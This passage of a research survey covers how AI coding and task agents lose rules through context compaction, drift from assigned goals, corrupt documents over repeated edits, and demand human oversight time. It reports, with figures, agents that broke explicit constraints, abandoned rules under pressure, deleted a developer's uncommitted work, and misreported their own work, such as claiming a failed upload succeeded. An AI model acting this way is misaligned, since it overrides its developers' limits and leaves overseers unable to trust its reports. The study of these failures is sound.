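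In Chen's tests, models that could see the whole conversation never broke a rule. After a single compaction, they broke the rule in 30% of runs. When Chen left the rule out from the start, they acted against it in 47% of runs, so compaction undid nearly two thirds of the rule's effect.

Chen then had several language models judge whether each of 81 compacted conversations still contained the rule. It survived in 18, and the agents obeyed it in all of them. In the other 63, the agents broke it 40% of the time. A further test with one model, GLM-5.1, supports a causal link between losing the rule and breaking it. The model broke the rule in 60% of runs when the summary omitted it, and in none after Chen added it back to the same summary.

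How often agents broke rules depended more on which model wrote the summary than on which model acted on it. In a test of three models, agents working from GLM-5.1's summaries broke rules in 7–13% of runs, whichever model was acting, compared with 33–93% for agents working from DeepSeek's summaries.

Chen used very short summaries to force a choice between the rule and the rest of the history, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. In a separate test, when summaries were limited to 300 words, 88% of the rules survived and agents broke them 7% of the time. With a 15-word limit, 23% survived and agents broke them 28% of the time.

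Compaction also increased violations of local rules far more than violations of general safety norms. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for rules such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for prohibitions on actions such as deleting a production database, which many models avoid without being told. The schema rule is a local rule like the spending limit, since adding a column is normal work that only this company has a reason to forbid.

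In these tests, violations did not increase when Chen placed the rule in the system message, a block of instructions that the harness keeps out of compaction. Adding the rule again after every compaction brought violations back to zero and used about 47 tokens. Someone still has to recognise which sentences are rules, which is harder when a developer mentions one in passing.

### What the agent takes to be settled

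A summary can also misstate whether a question has been settled. In CompAct-Bench, about half of the failed runs followed a summary that presented an unresolved hypothesis as a conclusion. Conversely, an agent can reopen a question it had already answered.

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, studied one such case in detail. An agent running on Qwen3.8-27B had to find out why text copied from a terminal program had stray spaces and line breaks, and to fix it with an extension. After a long investigation, it worked out how to intercept the program's own copy function and decided in its private reasoning to do so. Its context window filled before it had written any of the extension. After compaction, the agent built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the better solution, intercepting the copy function, was impossible.

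The researchers restarted this session many times from the moment before the compaction. The agent kept to its plan in all 15 runs with compaction switched off, and in 13 of 35 with the harness's default summary. It did so in 24 of 35 runs with Woolford and Suzuki's own method, which keeps every user message and all of the agent's visible text word for word, tells the agent what is missing, and lets it query the full log.

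The request and the files were the same in every run, but agents were more cautious after compaction. In six of the 15 uncompacted runs, the agent wondered whether interception was possible or too fragile, but the answer was in its history and it soon moved on. After compaction, agents had the same doubts about the same code but no longer had the answer. In 14 of the 22 runs where the agent abandoned the plan after a default summary, it did so because it believed interception was impossible. In others, it rejected interception as too fragile or as more than the user had asked for.

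The harness did not show the agent's reasoning to the model that wrote the default summaries, and in 26 of the 35 that model wrote flatly that interception could not be done. Some agents then treated this claim as their own finding, and one wrote that it had "confirmed earlier" that there was no public way to do it. But the wording of the summary had no clear link to whether a run kept the plan, so the missing answer may have done more harm than the false claim.

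Woolford and Suzuki also had GPT-6.1 Terra continue the same session. All 20 of its default summaries described the investigation as finished with no usable solution found, and none of the 20 runs kept the plan. With a version of the researchers' method that could not retrieve the earlier reasoning, 14 of 20 runs kept it.

The researchers chose this session because compaction had gone wrong in it, so the figures do not show how often agents lose a decision this way. They also designed the method that performed best. The case does show a loss that a check for surviving facts could miss. With the researchers' full method, agents that queried the log kept the plan in 20 of 26 runs, compared with 4 of 9 for those that did not, although the queries may not be the reason. Most of the 37 queries were for the exact output of an earlier command. Eight concerned the design or earlier decisions, and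 six of those returned the plan. Five of the six agents adopted it at once and carried it out. The sixth queried the log after settling on another approach and did not go back to the plan.

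## How goals, rules and work products drift

An agent can also drift from its assignment while its context window still holds every instruction. Drift is a cumulative, unrequested departure from the assigned goal, the stated rules or the correct state of the work, such as the gradual redesign of the forms in the web application migration.

Drift is cumulative, unlike random error. If the agent misspells a label in part three and another in part eight, the two slips are unrelated. The redesigned forms are connected because the agent used the first form it had tidied as the pattern for the others.

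When an agent stops following a rule that is still in its context window, it is hard to tell whether the cause is context loss or drift. Repeating the rule helps to distinguish them. The cause was context loss if the agent starts following the rule again, and drift if it acknowledges the rule but keeps breaking it.

An agent may also have a good reason to change its plan. Suppose the payment provider has retired the interface that the old application used. If the agent switches to the new interface and reports the switch, it still has the same goal, and the developer would presumably approve. But if it finds the new interface difficult and drops payments without telling the developer, it has changed the goal.

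A harder case is an agent that quotes its goal correctly but acts on a narrower one. On Tuesday it says it is moving the application without changing how the application behaves, but it is working only on what the tests cover. Its goal has drifted if it compared the old and new behaviour on Monday and then gradually stopped. If it looked only at the tests from the start, it misunderstood the assignment rather than drifting from it. Only the log of its actions can show which happened, because the agent would give the same answer in both cases.

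Some long runs fail too suddenly to count as drift. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test called Vending-Bench, in which agents run a simulated vending machine business, sometimes for 20 million tokens or more. Capable models make a profit in most runs, but every model has some runs in which it collapses into a loop and rarely recovers. These collapses have no clear link to the context window filling up, so context loss alone probably does not explain them.

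### Goals under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models act as portfolio managers at a fictional investment firm. The system message set a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Each step was one trading quarter, in which the agent saw new prices and bought or sold shares. Some stocks suited the assigned goal and others suited a competing goal, such as maximising profit. The researchers could therefore use the trades to measure drift, without relying on what the agent wrote about its aims.

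The agent then came under pressure from news about more successful competitors, emails from unhappy stakeholders, and unrelated technical questions. Once it had begun to buy the wrong stocks, it also received news praising the new strategy. None of these messages told it to change its goal. The drift score is the drop in the share of the budget spent on suitable stocks, compared with an undisturbed run. A drop from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2.

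Arike and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. When the system message only stated the goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Nearly all of this drift disappeared when the message added that this was the agent's only goal and that it should completely ignore the other goal. Some of the original drift may therefore have been a reasonable reading of a loose instruction. A human manager might also soften a strategy after enough complaints from the people whose money they manage.

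Agents had more difficulty switching goals. In another version, the agent had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then return to cutting emissions and sell its high-emission stocks. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 quarters and more than 90,000 tokens, and drifted only slightly, by failing to sell some high-emission stocks. The other models also drifted more by keeping high-emission stocks than by buying new ones.

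To find the cause of the drift, the researchers replaced the profit phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so the amount of text was not the main cause. They then kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's past responses with random strings, and drift increased with the number of such responses. Arike and colleagues suggest that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour. However, an agent that copies random strings cannot trade, and the score counts that as maximum drift, which weakens this evidence. Most of the correlations were also not statistically significant.

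*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the trading simulation with newer models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Only GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably over 30 quarters of pressure with a very explicit system message. But when newer models took over runs in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

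A company could easily create the same situation by switching models halfway through a job or by letting a cheap agent start work that a better one finishes. The better agent would start with a history full of wrong decisions that it appeared to have made itself.

Menon and colleagues also observed drift in models that correctly recognised their goal. In one test, GPT-4o mini bought low-emission stocks as instructed, then kept buying them for ten quarters after the goal had changed to profit. Most of the models that then took over recognised the new goal and put new money into profitable stocks, but they did not sell the old ones. Only GPT-5.1 consistently finished the change within ten quarters. The researchers count this as drift because the system message required the agent to use the whole budget, including existing holdings. When they left that requirement out in a related test, GPT-5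 mini also failed to follow its goal perfectly, so unclear instructions can produce the same behaviour.

The results also depend on the task. In a simulated emergency room, agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones and came under pressure to treat the sickest first. Most models recovered fully after taking over from GPT-4o mini, perhaps because ordering a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. None of the models in these experiments is newer than 2025, so current agents may resist drift better.

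### Rules over many requests

Even an agent that never becomes less careful will probably break a rule eventually if it has many rules and many turns. An agent with ten rules and 100 turns has 1,000 opportunities to break one. If it keeps each rule 99.9% of the time, and the lapses are independent, the chance that it never breaks any is

$$0.999^{10\times 100} \approx 37\%.$$

With 20 rules, the chance falls to 14%. Neither figure involves drift, because the agent is as reliable in the last turn as in the first. Rules drift when the agent becomes more likely to break them as it works.

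*Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (Saebo, Gibson and colleagues, 2026) found such drift in some coding agents. Each agent received 12 programming requests in random order and one rule that applied to all of them. The harness kept the rule in the system message, so summarization could not remove it. In half the experiments, comments in the code argued against the rule. The researchers ran each experiment ten times with GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1.

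In a payment program, for example, the rule was to save time by relying on an earlier login check instead of checking again before sensitive operations. The code contained comments in favor of the extra security. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth request it broke the rule in every run. A language model that read the transcripts classified these violations as deliberate. The other two models mostly followed the rule.

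Agents drifted very little when the rule required security and the comments argued for speed or convenience. Saebo and colleagues conclude that agents more readily abandon rules that conflict with values from their training, such as security and privacy. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, as it sometimes broke a rule that required it to anonymise personal data before exporting it.

A careful engineer would question some of the rules, such as an instruction to write passwords directly into the code. If the agent reads in a comment that auditors have forbidden this, it has good reason to stop and ask. But the developer may have had a reason the agent doesn't know, as with the database schema, so ignoring the rule without asking is still a failure.

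The number of turns had a much weaker effect without hostile comments. GPT-5 mini and Grok Code Fast 1 broke the password rule more often in later requests, but the transcripts contained little sign that they had planned to, so they may have been unable to follow it properly. With comments, each new request exposed the agent to more arguments against the rule, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more turns from that of more arguments. It also gave the agent only one rule at a time, so it does not show whether agents follow each rule less well when they have many.

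### Documents that lose their content

The work itself can drift even when the agent tries to follow every instruction. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark covering 52 fields, from accounting and Python programming to crystallography and music notation. It contains 310 sets of real documents, each with five to ten editing tasks.

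Every editing task comes with its inverse. In one example, the model splits a charity's accounts into a separate file for each type of expense, then merges the files back into one in order of date. A perfect model would recover the original, so the researchers don't need a person to write a correct answer. They ran ten of these round trips in a row, or 20 edits, and compared the result with the original. For each field, they wrote a program that ignores harmless changes, such as writing 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms, but counts a wrong quantity as an error.

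All 19 models damaged the documents. Gemini 3.1 Pro preserved 80.9% of the content after 20 edits, Claude Opus 4.6 preserved 73.1% and GPT-5.4 preserved 71.5%. These three lost 25% on average, and all 19 lost about half. If the 25% loss were spread evenly, each edit would destroy

$$1 - 0.75^{1/20} \approx 1.4\%$$

of the content that was left. That would be a gradual decline that a user might notice and correct from time to time.

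The real losses were much less even than a steady decline, which would have lowered the score by less than 3 points per round trip. Laban and colleagues call a round trip a critical failure if it lowers the score by at least 10 points, and these failures accounted for about 80% of the total damage. With Claude Opus 4.6, half of the runs had at least one. The published figures imply that critical failures took a total of roughly 47 points off each affected run, while all smaller errors took off an average of less than 4 points per run.

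Only 14% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, so a user who checks the first few edits can get a false sense of security. The stronger models' errors were also harder to see, because these models mostly kept the content but introduced mistakes into it, while weaker models mostly deleted it.

Each of these failures might be a random error, but the damage accumulates because the next edit starts from the damaged version and has almost no chance of restoring what is missing. The losses were greater in larger documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of the content in documents of about 1,000 tokens, but only 59.9% in documents ten times as long. In a separate test of 100 edits, it had preserved 58.7% by the end and was still losing content, though more slowly.

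Results varied greatly by field. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the researchers' standard of 98% in only 11 of the 52 fields. Four GPT models scored about 6 points lower on average when given tools for reading files, writing files and running code, although GPT-5.4 scored only 3 points lower. The harness was basic, and the models often rewrote whole files when they could have changed a few lines with a program.

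Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of how well models preserve content when nobody checks between steps. The test does not measure whether models complete tasks or whether users are satisfied. The follow-up reports content losses of roughly 19–34% for strong models, but less than 1% for Python, and adds that commercial systems can reduce the loss with verification and specialised tools.

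This is a fair limit on the headline figure. Few people ask for ten changes and then have every one reversed, and a user who keeps old versions can recover from a bad edit. But a wrong number in a set of accounts still matters, even if the agent completed the edit that caused it. The models also date from early 2026 or before, and progress has been fast. The tested version of GPT-4o, which came out 16 months before the tested version of GPT-5.4, preserved only 14.7%.

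### How drift feeds itself

In DELEGATE-52, each edit is a new session, so the model sees the current document but not earlier versions. If one edit changes 200 grams of butter to 800, the model in the next session can't compare the recipe with the original and treats 800 grams as correct.

A model can treat its own answers in the same way within a session, as Qwen3-8B did when Serval altered its running count. The error persisted but did not grow, so this is the simplest form of the problem. When irrelevant text disrupted the count, the model rarely recovered after its first mistake, and on one machine 5,072 of its 8,000 answers contained a wrong count. When Serval later repeated the disruption but supplied the correct count before every message, none of the 20 runs had a counting error, compared with 15 of 20 without the reminder.

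Agents also build on their own defective work, which may be one reason the agents in Multi-step SWE rarely passed a step after failing the one before it.

Earlier mistakes can do harm even when later work does not depend on them. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words, each with a number. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An old mistake carried forward therefore cannot lower this measure, though it could explain the falling accuracy in Mittal's experiment.

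Sinha and colleagues then rewrote the model's past answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were nearly perfect at that turn when their history was correct but did worse when it contained errors, so the length of the text did not explain the drop. The researchers call this self-conditioning. They argue that models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and that the most likely continuation of a series of mistakes is another mistake.

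Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models that did not reason first, showing only the most recent turns helped, but that works only when later steps don't depend on earlier ones.

Reasoning helps less on harder problems. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check these before writing their own. On one set of competition mathematics problems, a single wrong solution lowered the accuracy of Qwen3-32B from 55% to 31%, GPT-5 from 88% to 82% and Gemini 3 Pro from 94% to 90%. On some other sets, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost little or no accuracy.

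The open models usually remained less accurate even when told in the prompt that the earlier solution was wrong. In an arithmetic puzzle, their new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong one than solutions written from scratch were. Both studies tested Qwen3-32B, so the difference in results probably comes from the tasks. A model can recalculate a running total without looking at its old answers, but Cheng and colleagues required the models to examine the wrong solutions.

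Other tests suggest that general ability does not remove the problem. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that wrong answers earlier in a conversation can cause models to make mistakes even on problems they otherwise solve consistently. *When Context Misleads* (2026) found that larger Qwen3 models were better at learning from examples in their context but worse at resisting misleading ones. The commercial model Gemini 3.5 Flash scored under 14% on the paper's measure of resistance.

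A coding agent's failed attempt can do harm even after the agent has abandoned it. A fresh session with the original files and a short note about what failed might work better than a tenth attempt in the same conversation, although the note can leave out something the agent needs.

### How many failures are drift

Falling scores on long tasks do not show how often drift is the cause. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for working 3D scenes. On one of its tasks, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code fell to about a fifth of their short-task level when a scene had 13 linked stages. GPT-6 Astra's score fell much less in OpenAI's own coding harness. The agents may have drifted, or the longer scenes may have offered more chances for an ordinary mistake.

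*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) classifies failures by cause. Its benchmark, HORIZON, lengthens tasks step by step on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots. The researchers collected more than 3,100 runs by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models and used a language model to sort the failures into seven categories. None of the categories is called drift, but the paper's examples allow a comparison with it.

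| HORIZON category | Example | Is it drift? |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | A robot drops a block by chance and does not look again | No |
| Instruction | A robot puts a block in the matching bowl when told to use a mismatching one | No, it misread the task |
| Planning error | An agent deletes a backup before it has finished moving the data | No, it made one bad decision |
| History error accumulation | An early table wrongly includes deleted records, and every later analysis uses it | Yes |
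| Memory limitation | Earlier figures fall out of the context window | No, this is context loss |
| Catastrophic forgetting | An agent told never to touch the payments tables later proposes to change them | Usually context loss |
| False assumption | An agent assumes that every table has a certain column | No |

The first four categories made up 72.5% of the failures and the last three 27.5%. Drift falls mainly under history error accumulation, which is one of the first four categories. The other three in that group are not drift. Wang and colleagues identify planning errors, memory limits and forgetting as the main problems on long tasks. Drift therefore probably accounts for a minority of these failures, but its exact share can't be calculated from the grouped figures.

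Even a separate figure for history error accumulation would measure drift only roughly. The category includes agents that repeatedly click the same broken button, which are stuck rather than drifting, and one failure can belong to several categories. The researchers checked the language model's labels against a person's on only 40 runs. Agreement was high, at 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but two human experts agreed with each other less, at 0.61.

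Sinha and colleagues made a separate estimate from published descriptions of failed runs. They judged that self-conditioning resembled about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a shopping test) and 48% on ALFWorld (a set of simulated household tasks). They looked for agents that repeated or built on earlier mistakes, so their count includes agents that were merely stuck but leaves out changes in goals or rules that involved no repeated mistake.

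The often-cited *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports results from 847 simulated workflows. Drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions, and task success was 50.6% in drifting systems, compared with 87.3% in stable ones. Rath also modelled the agents' behaviour and the standard for a correct result, so these figures reflect the model's assumptions. They are not evidence of how often real agents drift, nor does the reported 81.5% reduction from combining Rath's three remedies show that the remedies work on real agents.

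## How much human effort agents require

People make up for an agent's unfinished work, false reports, lost rules and drift by spending time instructing it, watching it work, checking the result and fixing what is wrong. In the web application migration, the developer writes the first message on Monday, checks on the run a few times, tests the ten parts on Tuesday and fixes payments.

Each kind of effort leaves different traces.

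| Effort | Where researchers can measure it | What they easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing | Session logs, which contain every message the user sends | Thinking about the task before typing |
| Watching | Time records and screen recordings | Half an eye on the agent during other work |
| Checking | Time records and screen recordings | Checks that someone else does later |
| Repairing | Session logs, and version history that shows how much of the agent's code survives | Faults that nobody has found yet |

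Researchers can ask about all four kinds of oversight in a survey, but the answers depend on what people remember and what they count as work. A controlled trial compares how long tasks take with and without AI. The time measured with AI includes every kind of oversight, but researchers cannot tell how much each kind took unless they also record what people do.

Instructing an agent can be a large job. In about 14% of the Claude Code sessions that Anthropic analysed, users were planning or exploring, for instance learning how an existing system works before changing it.

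### Corrections in session logs

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 sessions from 1,639 code repositories for moments when a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work. The language model GPT-5.4 identified 29,896 possible episodes, then rejected almost half on a second pass for lack of evidence, which left 16,118. Two experts reviewed 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

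| What the agent did | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | Turned a minimal database change into a full migration |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | Built infinite scroll instead of separate pages |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | Reported a successful upload that had failed |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | Broke a feature that had worked before |
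| Misdiagnosed the project | 11.6% | Blamed the cache for a build failure in one file |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | Changed the code when the developer had asked a question |
| Ran a command wrongly | 2.9% | Used an incorrect path |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one episode can belong to several rows. Faulty code appears in fewer than a fifth of the episodes, but its true share is probably higher. Developers can fix a small bug in their editor without mentioning it, whereas they usually have to tell the agent that it has ignored an instruction.

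In 90.5% of episodes, the agent made extra work for the developer or reduced their trust but did not damage the system. Another 8.4% involved damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse, such as an agent rewriting a project's history and deleting the developer's uncommitted work. These severity labels are the least reliable in the study, since GPT-5.4's labels matched the experts' on only 64% of a test sample.

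The low rate of damage also depended on developers being there to object. Tang and colleagues doubt that this protection will last as agents do more work in the background. They found some support for this concern when they compared agents inside a code editor with agents that developers run from a terminal, often for broader tasks. Of the damage done by terminal agents, 39% reached beyond the code to the wider project or to outside systems, for example by putting the wrong page on a live website, compared with 14% for editor agents.

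The study's logs showed how the problem was resolved in only 1,504 episodes, or 9.3%. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem only after the developer objected. That figure is high partly because the researchers found episodes by looking for objections, so a mistake that an agent noticed and fixed by itself would rarely have entered the data. It therefore does not estimate how often agents correct their own mistakes.

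Problems tended to recur. After a session with at least one episode, the next session in the same repository also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session with none. One bad session may not have caused the next, since some projects are harder and some developers object more readily. The same kinds of problem also recurred. Wrongly run commands were about four times as common as usual when the previous troubled session had also contained one. An agent that keeps using the wrong path will probably continue until someone corrects the path in its standing instructions, which is also part of the work of repair.

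Episodes per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Agents improved over that period, but the fall may also be partly due to developers moving towards terminal agents, which had 0.05 episodes per message, compared with 0.13 for agents in editors. For both types of agent, a growing share of episodes involved broken constraints. The share involving misreported work also grew overall, but the increase was not statistically significant for either type alone.

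About a quarter of these sessions came from the SWE-chat dataset, which has since grown to almost 18,000 sessions. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its response in 45.7%, where a turn runs from the user's message to the end of the agent's reply. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

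Tang and colleagues found trouble in about one message in twenty, and Baumann and colleagues in nearly one in two, although the two studies drew partly on the same collection of sessions. Most of the gap probably comes from what they counted. Baumann and colleagues classified every message separately, so five complaints about one bug count five times. Tang and colleagues would record those complaints as one episode, and only if the quoted evidence held up on their second pass.

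Pushback is also a broad category. A developer who asks for a wider margin has pushed back, but the request may take ten seconds and the agent may have done nothing wrong. The most common type of user in SWE-chat was the "expert nitpicker", who has a stable goal and corrects details until the result fits. A language model rated the sessions from 0 to 100 and gave 87.5% of them at least 50.

Another measure of wasted work is how much of the agents' code developers discarded. Developers kept 59.4% of it in their commits, the versions they saved to the project, and left out almost 30%. The agents themselves had replaced most of the rest. An earlier release of SWE-chat put the share kept at 44%, a figure other papers still cite. When agents wrote practically all the committed code, 65% of their output survived, which Baumann and colleagues note could mean better code or less scrutiny.

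Coding sessions took a median of 10.7 minutes per 100 committed lines when the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 5.5 minutes when the developer and the agent both contributed. The logs leave out the time developers spent writing code outside the session, which makes joint work look faster than it was.

All these rates describe fairly close collaboration. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 20 seconds, nine in ten ended within a minute and a half, and only one in a thousand lasted 55 minutes or more. In Anthropic's own usage data, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. A developer who comes back after two days may send far fewer corrections than a user who objects to every second reply in a conversation of 20-second turns, but still spend more time on each because there is so much more to read first.

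### Oversight inside AI companies

Employees of AI companies delegate longer tasks and often run several agents at once. In September 2026, OpenAI published an analysis of tasks its own researchers had delegated, excluding those with unclear outcomes. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. The overall success rate for tasks of this length was therefore more than twice the rate of success without intervention.

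The analysis does not show how long the interventions took, and they could range from a one-line answer to an hour of debugging. It also leaves out any watching and checking that did not lead to a message. But agents also saved effort for people who do not appear in these sessions. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers with their experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them.

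Agents now work far more hours than the people who oversee them. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that the ratio at their company was six to one in August, counting only agents in interactive sessions. At that ratio, an employee who gives each hour of agent work five minutes of attention spends half the working day on it, and ten minutes would take the whole day.

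Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. They estimated that non-technical staff would need about half the working week just to read what their agents write. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the figures by department. At 250 words a minute, reading a week of agent output would take 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy work, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week.

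Nobody needs to read all of this output, since much of it is presumably of no interest once the work is done. But an engineer who sets aside four hours a week can read only about 1% and has to decide which 1% matters. Checking the work also takes longer than reading it. The developer of the web application could read the code for the payments page in minutes and still not know whether a payment goes through.

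Employees at Anthropic have responded by managing agents in bulk, which the report calls "meta-work". They write specifications for groups of agents, have one agent review another's output, and build agents that sort requests from other agents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of employees' interactive Claude sessions. Hochstein adds that the share was highest among infrastructure staff, at 29%.

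These figures are shares of sessions, so they do not mean that employees spend 22% of their hours managing agents. Some of this work also saves time, since a good monitoring tool may take an afternoon to build and save weeks of reading. But timing a single delegated task will miss this work, because it isn't tied to any one task.

Quiroz-Gutierrez also reports that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. This waiting time doesn't measure human effort, because the person may have been asleep or doing something more useful. Hochstein notes that the report never discusses whether keeping agents busy matters to the business.

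Agents' requests for help take effort to sort. One engineer complained that agents raise trivial and serious problems in the same urgent tone, so the engineer has to look at every request to find the one that can't wait. Hochstein connects this to research on automation from the early 2000s, in which Klein, Woods and others argued that a machine can work well with people only if it has some model of what they are doing.

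Both companies sell the agents they studied, and their staff use them far more heavily than most people do. Their figures are better evidence of what happens to a workplace with many agents than of how much oversight an ordinary company needs today.

### Time spent and time saved

Evidence from other workplaces comes mostly from surveys. The research institute of Glean, which sells AI software to businesses, surveyed 6,000 workers about AI tools. They reported that the tools saved them 11 hours a week but that they spent 6.4 hours a week on "botsitting", or looking after the tools. If the 11 hours were counted before subtracting botsitting, oversight uses up 58% of the time saved, leaving a net saving of 4.6 hours.

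The survey covers work well beyond programming, unlike most of the other sources. But it asks about AI tools in general, including chatbots that only answer questions, so it does not measure the human effort that long agent runs require. The vendor's institute behind it also has an interest in the subject. The largest weakness is that both numbers are workers' own estimates. The hours saved are harder to estimate, because people can remember an afternoon spent correcting a report but have to imagine how long the report would have taken without AI. If the tools actually saved 6.4 hours or less, there would be no net gain.

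Such estimates can be badly wrong. The clearest evidence is a controlled trial from early 2025, which METR (2026) has since followed up with newer tools. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, most of them an hour or two long, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster.

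The trial counted all the time a task took, including prompting, waiting, checking and repair, so it measures the whole burden more fairly than a count of messages would. But these developers knew their projects very well, which left an assistant less to add, and the tools predate most of the agents discussed here.

The follow-up began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The 10 developers from the original study now finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new ones finished 4% faster. The confidence interval runs from 38% faster to 9% slower for the returning developers and from 15% faster to 9% slower for the new ones, so AI may have had no effect on speed in either group.

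METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because the experiment lost the people and tasks that benefit most from AI. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, particularly at $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it.

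Running several agents also made it hard to say how long a task took. Developers often did unrelated work while an agent was busy, and some found it difficult to report their time. If a developer answers email for two hours while checking an agent's progress every few minutes, the time spent on the agent's task might be counted as ten minutes or two hours. The right figure depends on how much the checking slowed down the email.

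In a separate survey published in May, METR (2026) asked people several questions about how AI affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but the median estimates of the increase in the work's value were only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for extra tasks that they would otherwise not have thought worth doing. Looking back, respondents put the increase in value at 1.3 times in March 2025, in the middle of the period when METR's trial measured a slowdown. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right. Still, METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they had the trial in mind.

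### When delegation pays

Whether an agent saves effort on a given task depends on four quantities. Let $T$ be the time a person would need to do the task, $c$ the time they spend instructing the agent and checking its work, $s$ the agent's success rate, and $R$ the average time needed to repair a failure. Delegation saves time on average if

$$c + (1-s)R < T.$$

Take a task that would need three hours of a developer's time, with 45 minutes for instruction and checking. For the success rate, use 46%, the October figure that EconoTimes gives for unaided work by OpenAI's agents on tasks of two to four hours. Delegation then pays as long as

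$$R < \frac{T-c}{1-s} = \frac{3-0.75}{0.54} \approx 4.2\text{ hours}.$$

The break-even repair time is longer than the task itself. A developer who finds the failure during the check can throw the agent's work away, do the task in three hours and still save time on average, at 2.4 hours per task, so agents that fail more than half the time can be worth using. The 2.4-hour average may be too high, because the 54% of tasks counted as failures includes some that the agent finished after human help, which may have been only a short message.

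If the worst outcome is starting again, then $R = T$ and the condition becomes $s > c/T$. The success rate only has to exceed the share of the task's time that goes into instruction and checking, which is 25% in this example. In March the success rate was 23%, so the same developer would have lost about four minutes per task. By October the developer would have saved 38 minutes per task.

The time saved also depends on the type of work. If the 25% success rate of OpenAI's agents on serving code held for three-hour tasks, delegating them would save the developer no time. At the agents' 79% success rate on monitoring training runs, delegation would cut the developer's time per task from three hours to 1.4.

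Short tasks are a poor fit for agents unless the instructions are short too. If a person could do a task in 30 minutes but needs 20 minutes to explain it and check the result, delegating it saves time on average only if the agent succeeds more than two thirds of the time.

All of this assumes that the check finds every failure. A missed fault can take far more work to repair, because people may already have built on the faulty work. In the migration, if customers were the first to discover the payments fault, the developer would have to restore the old application and sort out the orders placed in the meantime. The table shows what happens to the three-hour task if repairing a missed fault takes 12 hours.

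| What happens after a failure | Average human time per task |
|---|---|
| The check finds it, and a repair takes 1 hour | 1.3 hours |
| The check finds it, and the developer redoes the task in 3 hours | 2.4 hours |
| As in the previous row, but the check misses one failure in four, which later takes 12 hours | 3.6 hours |
| The check misses every failure, and each later takes 12 hours | 7.2 hours |

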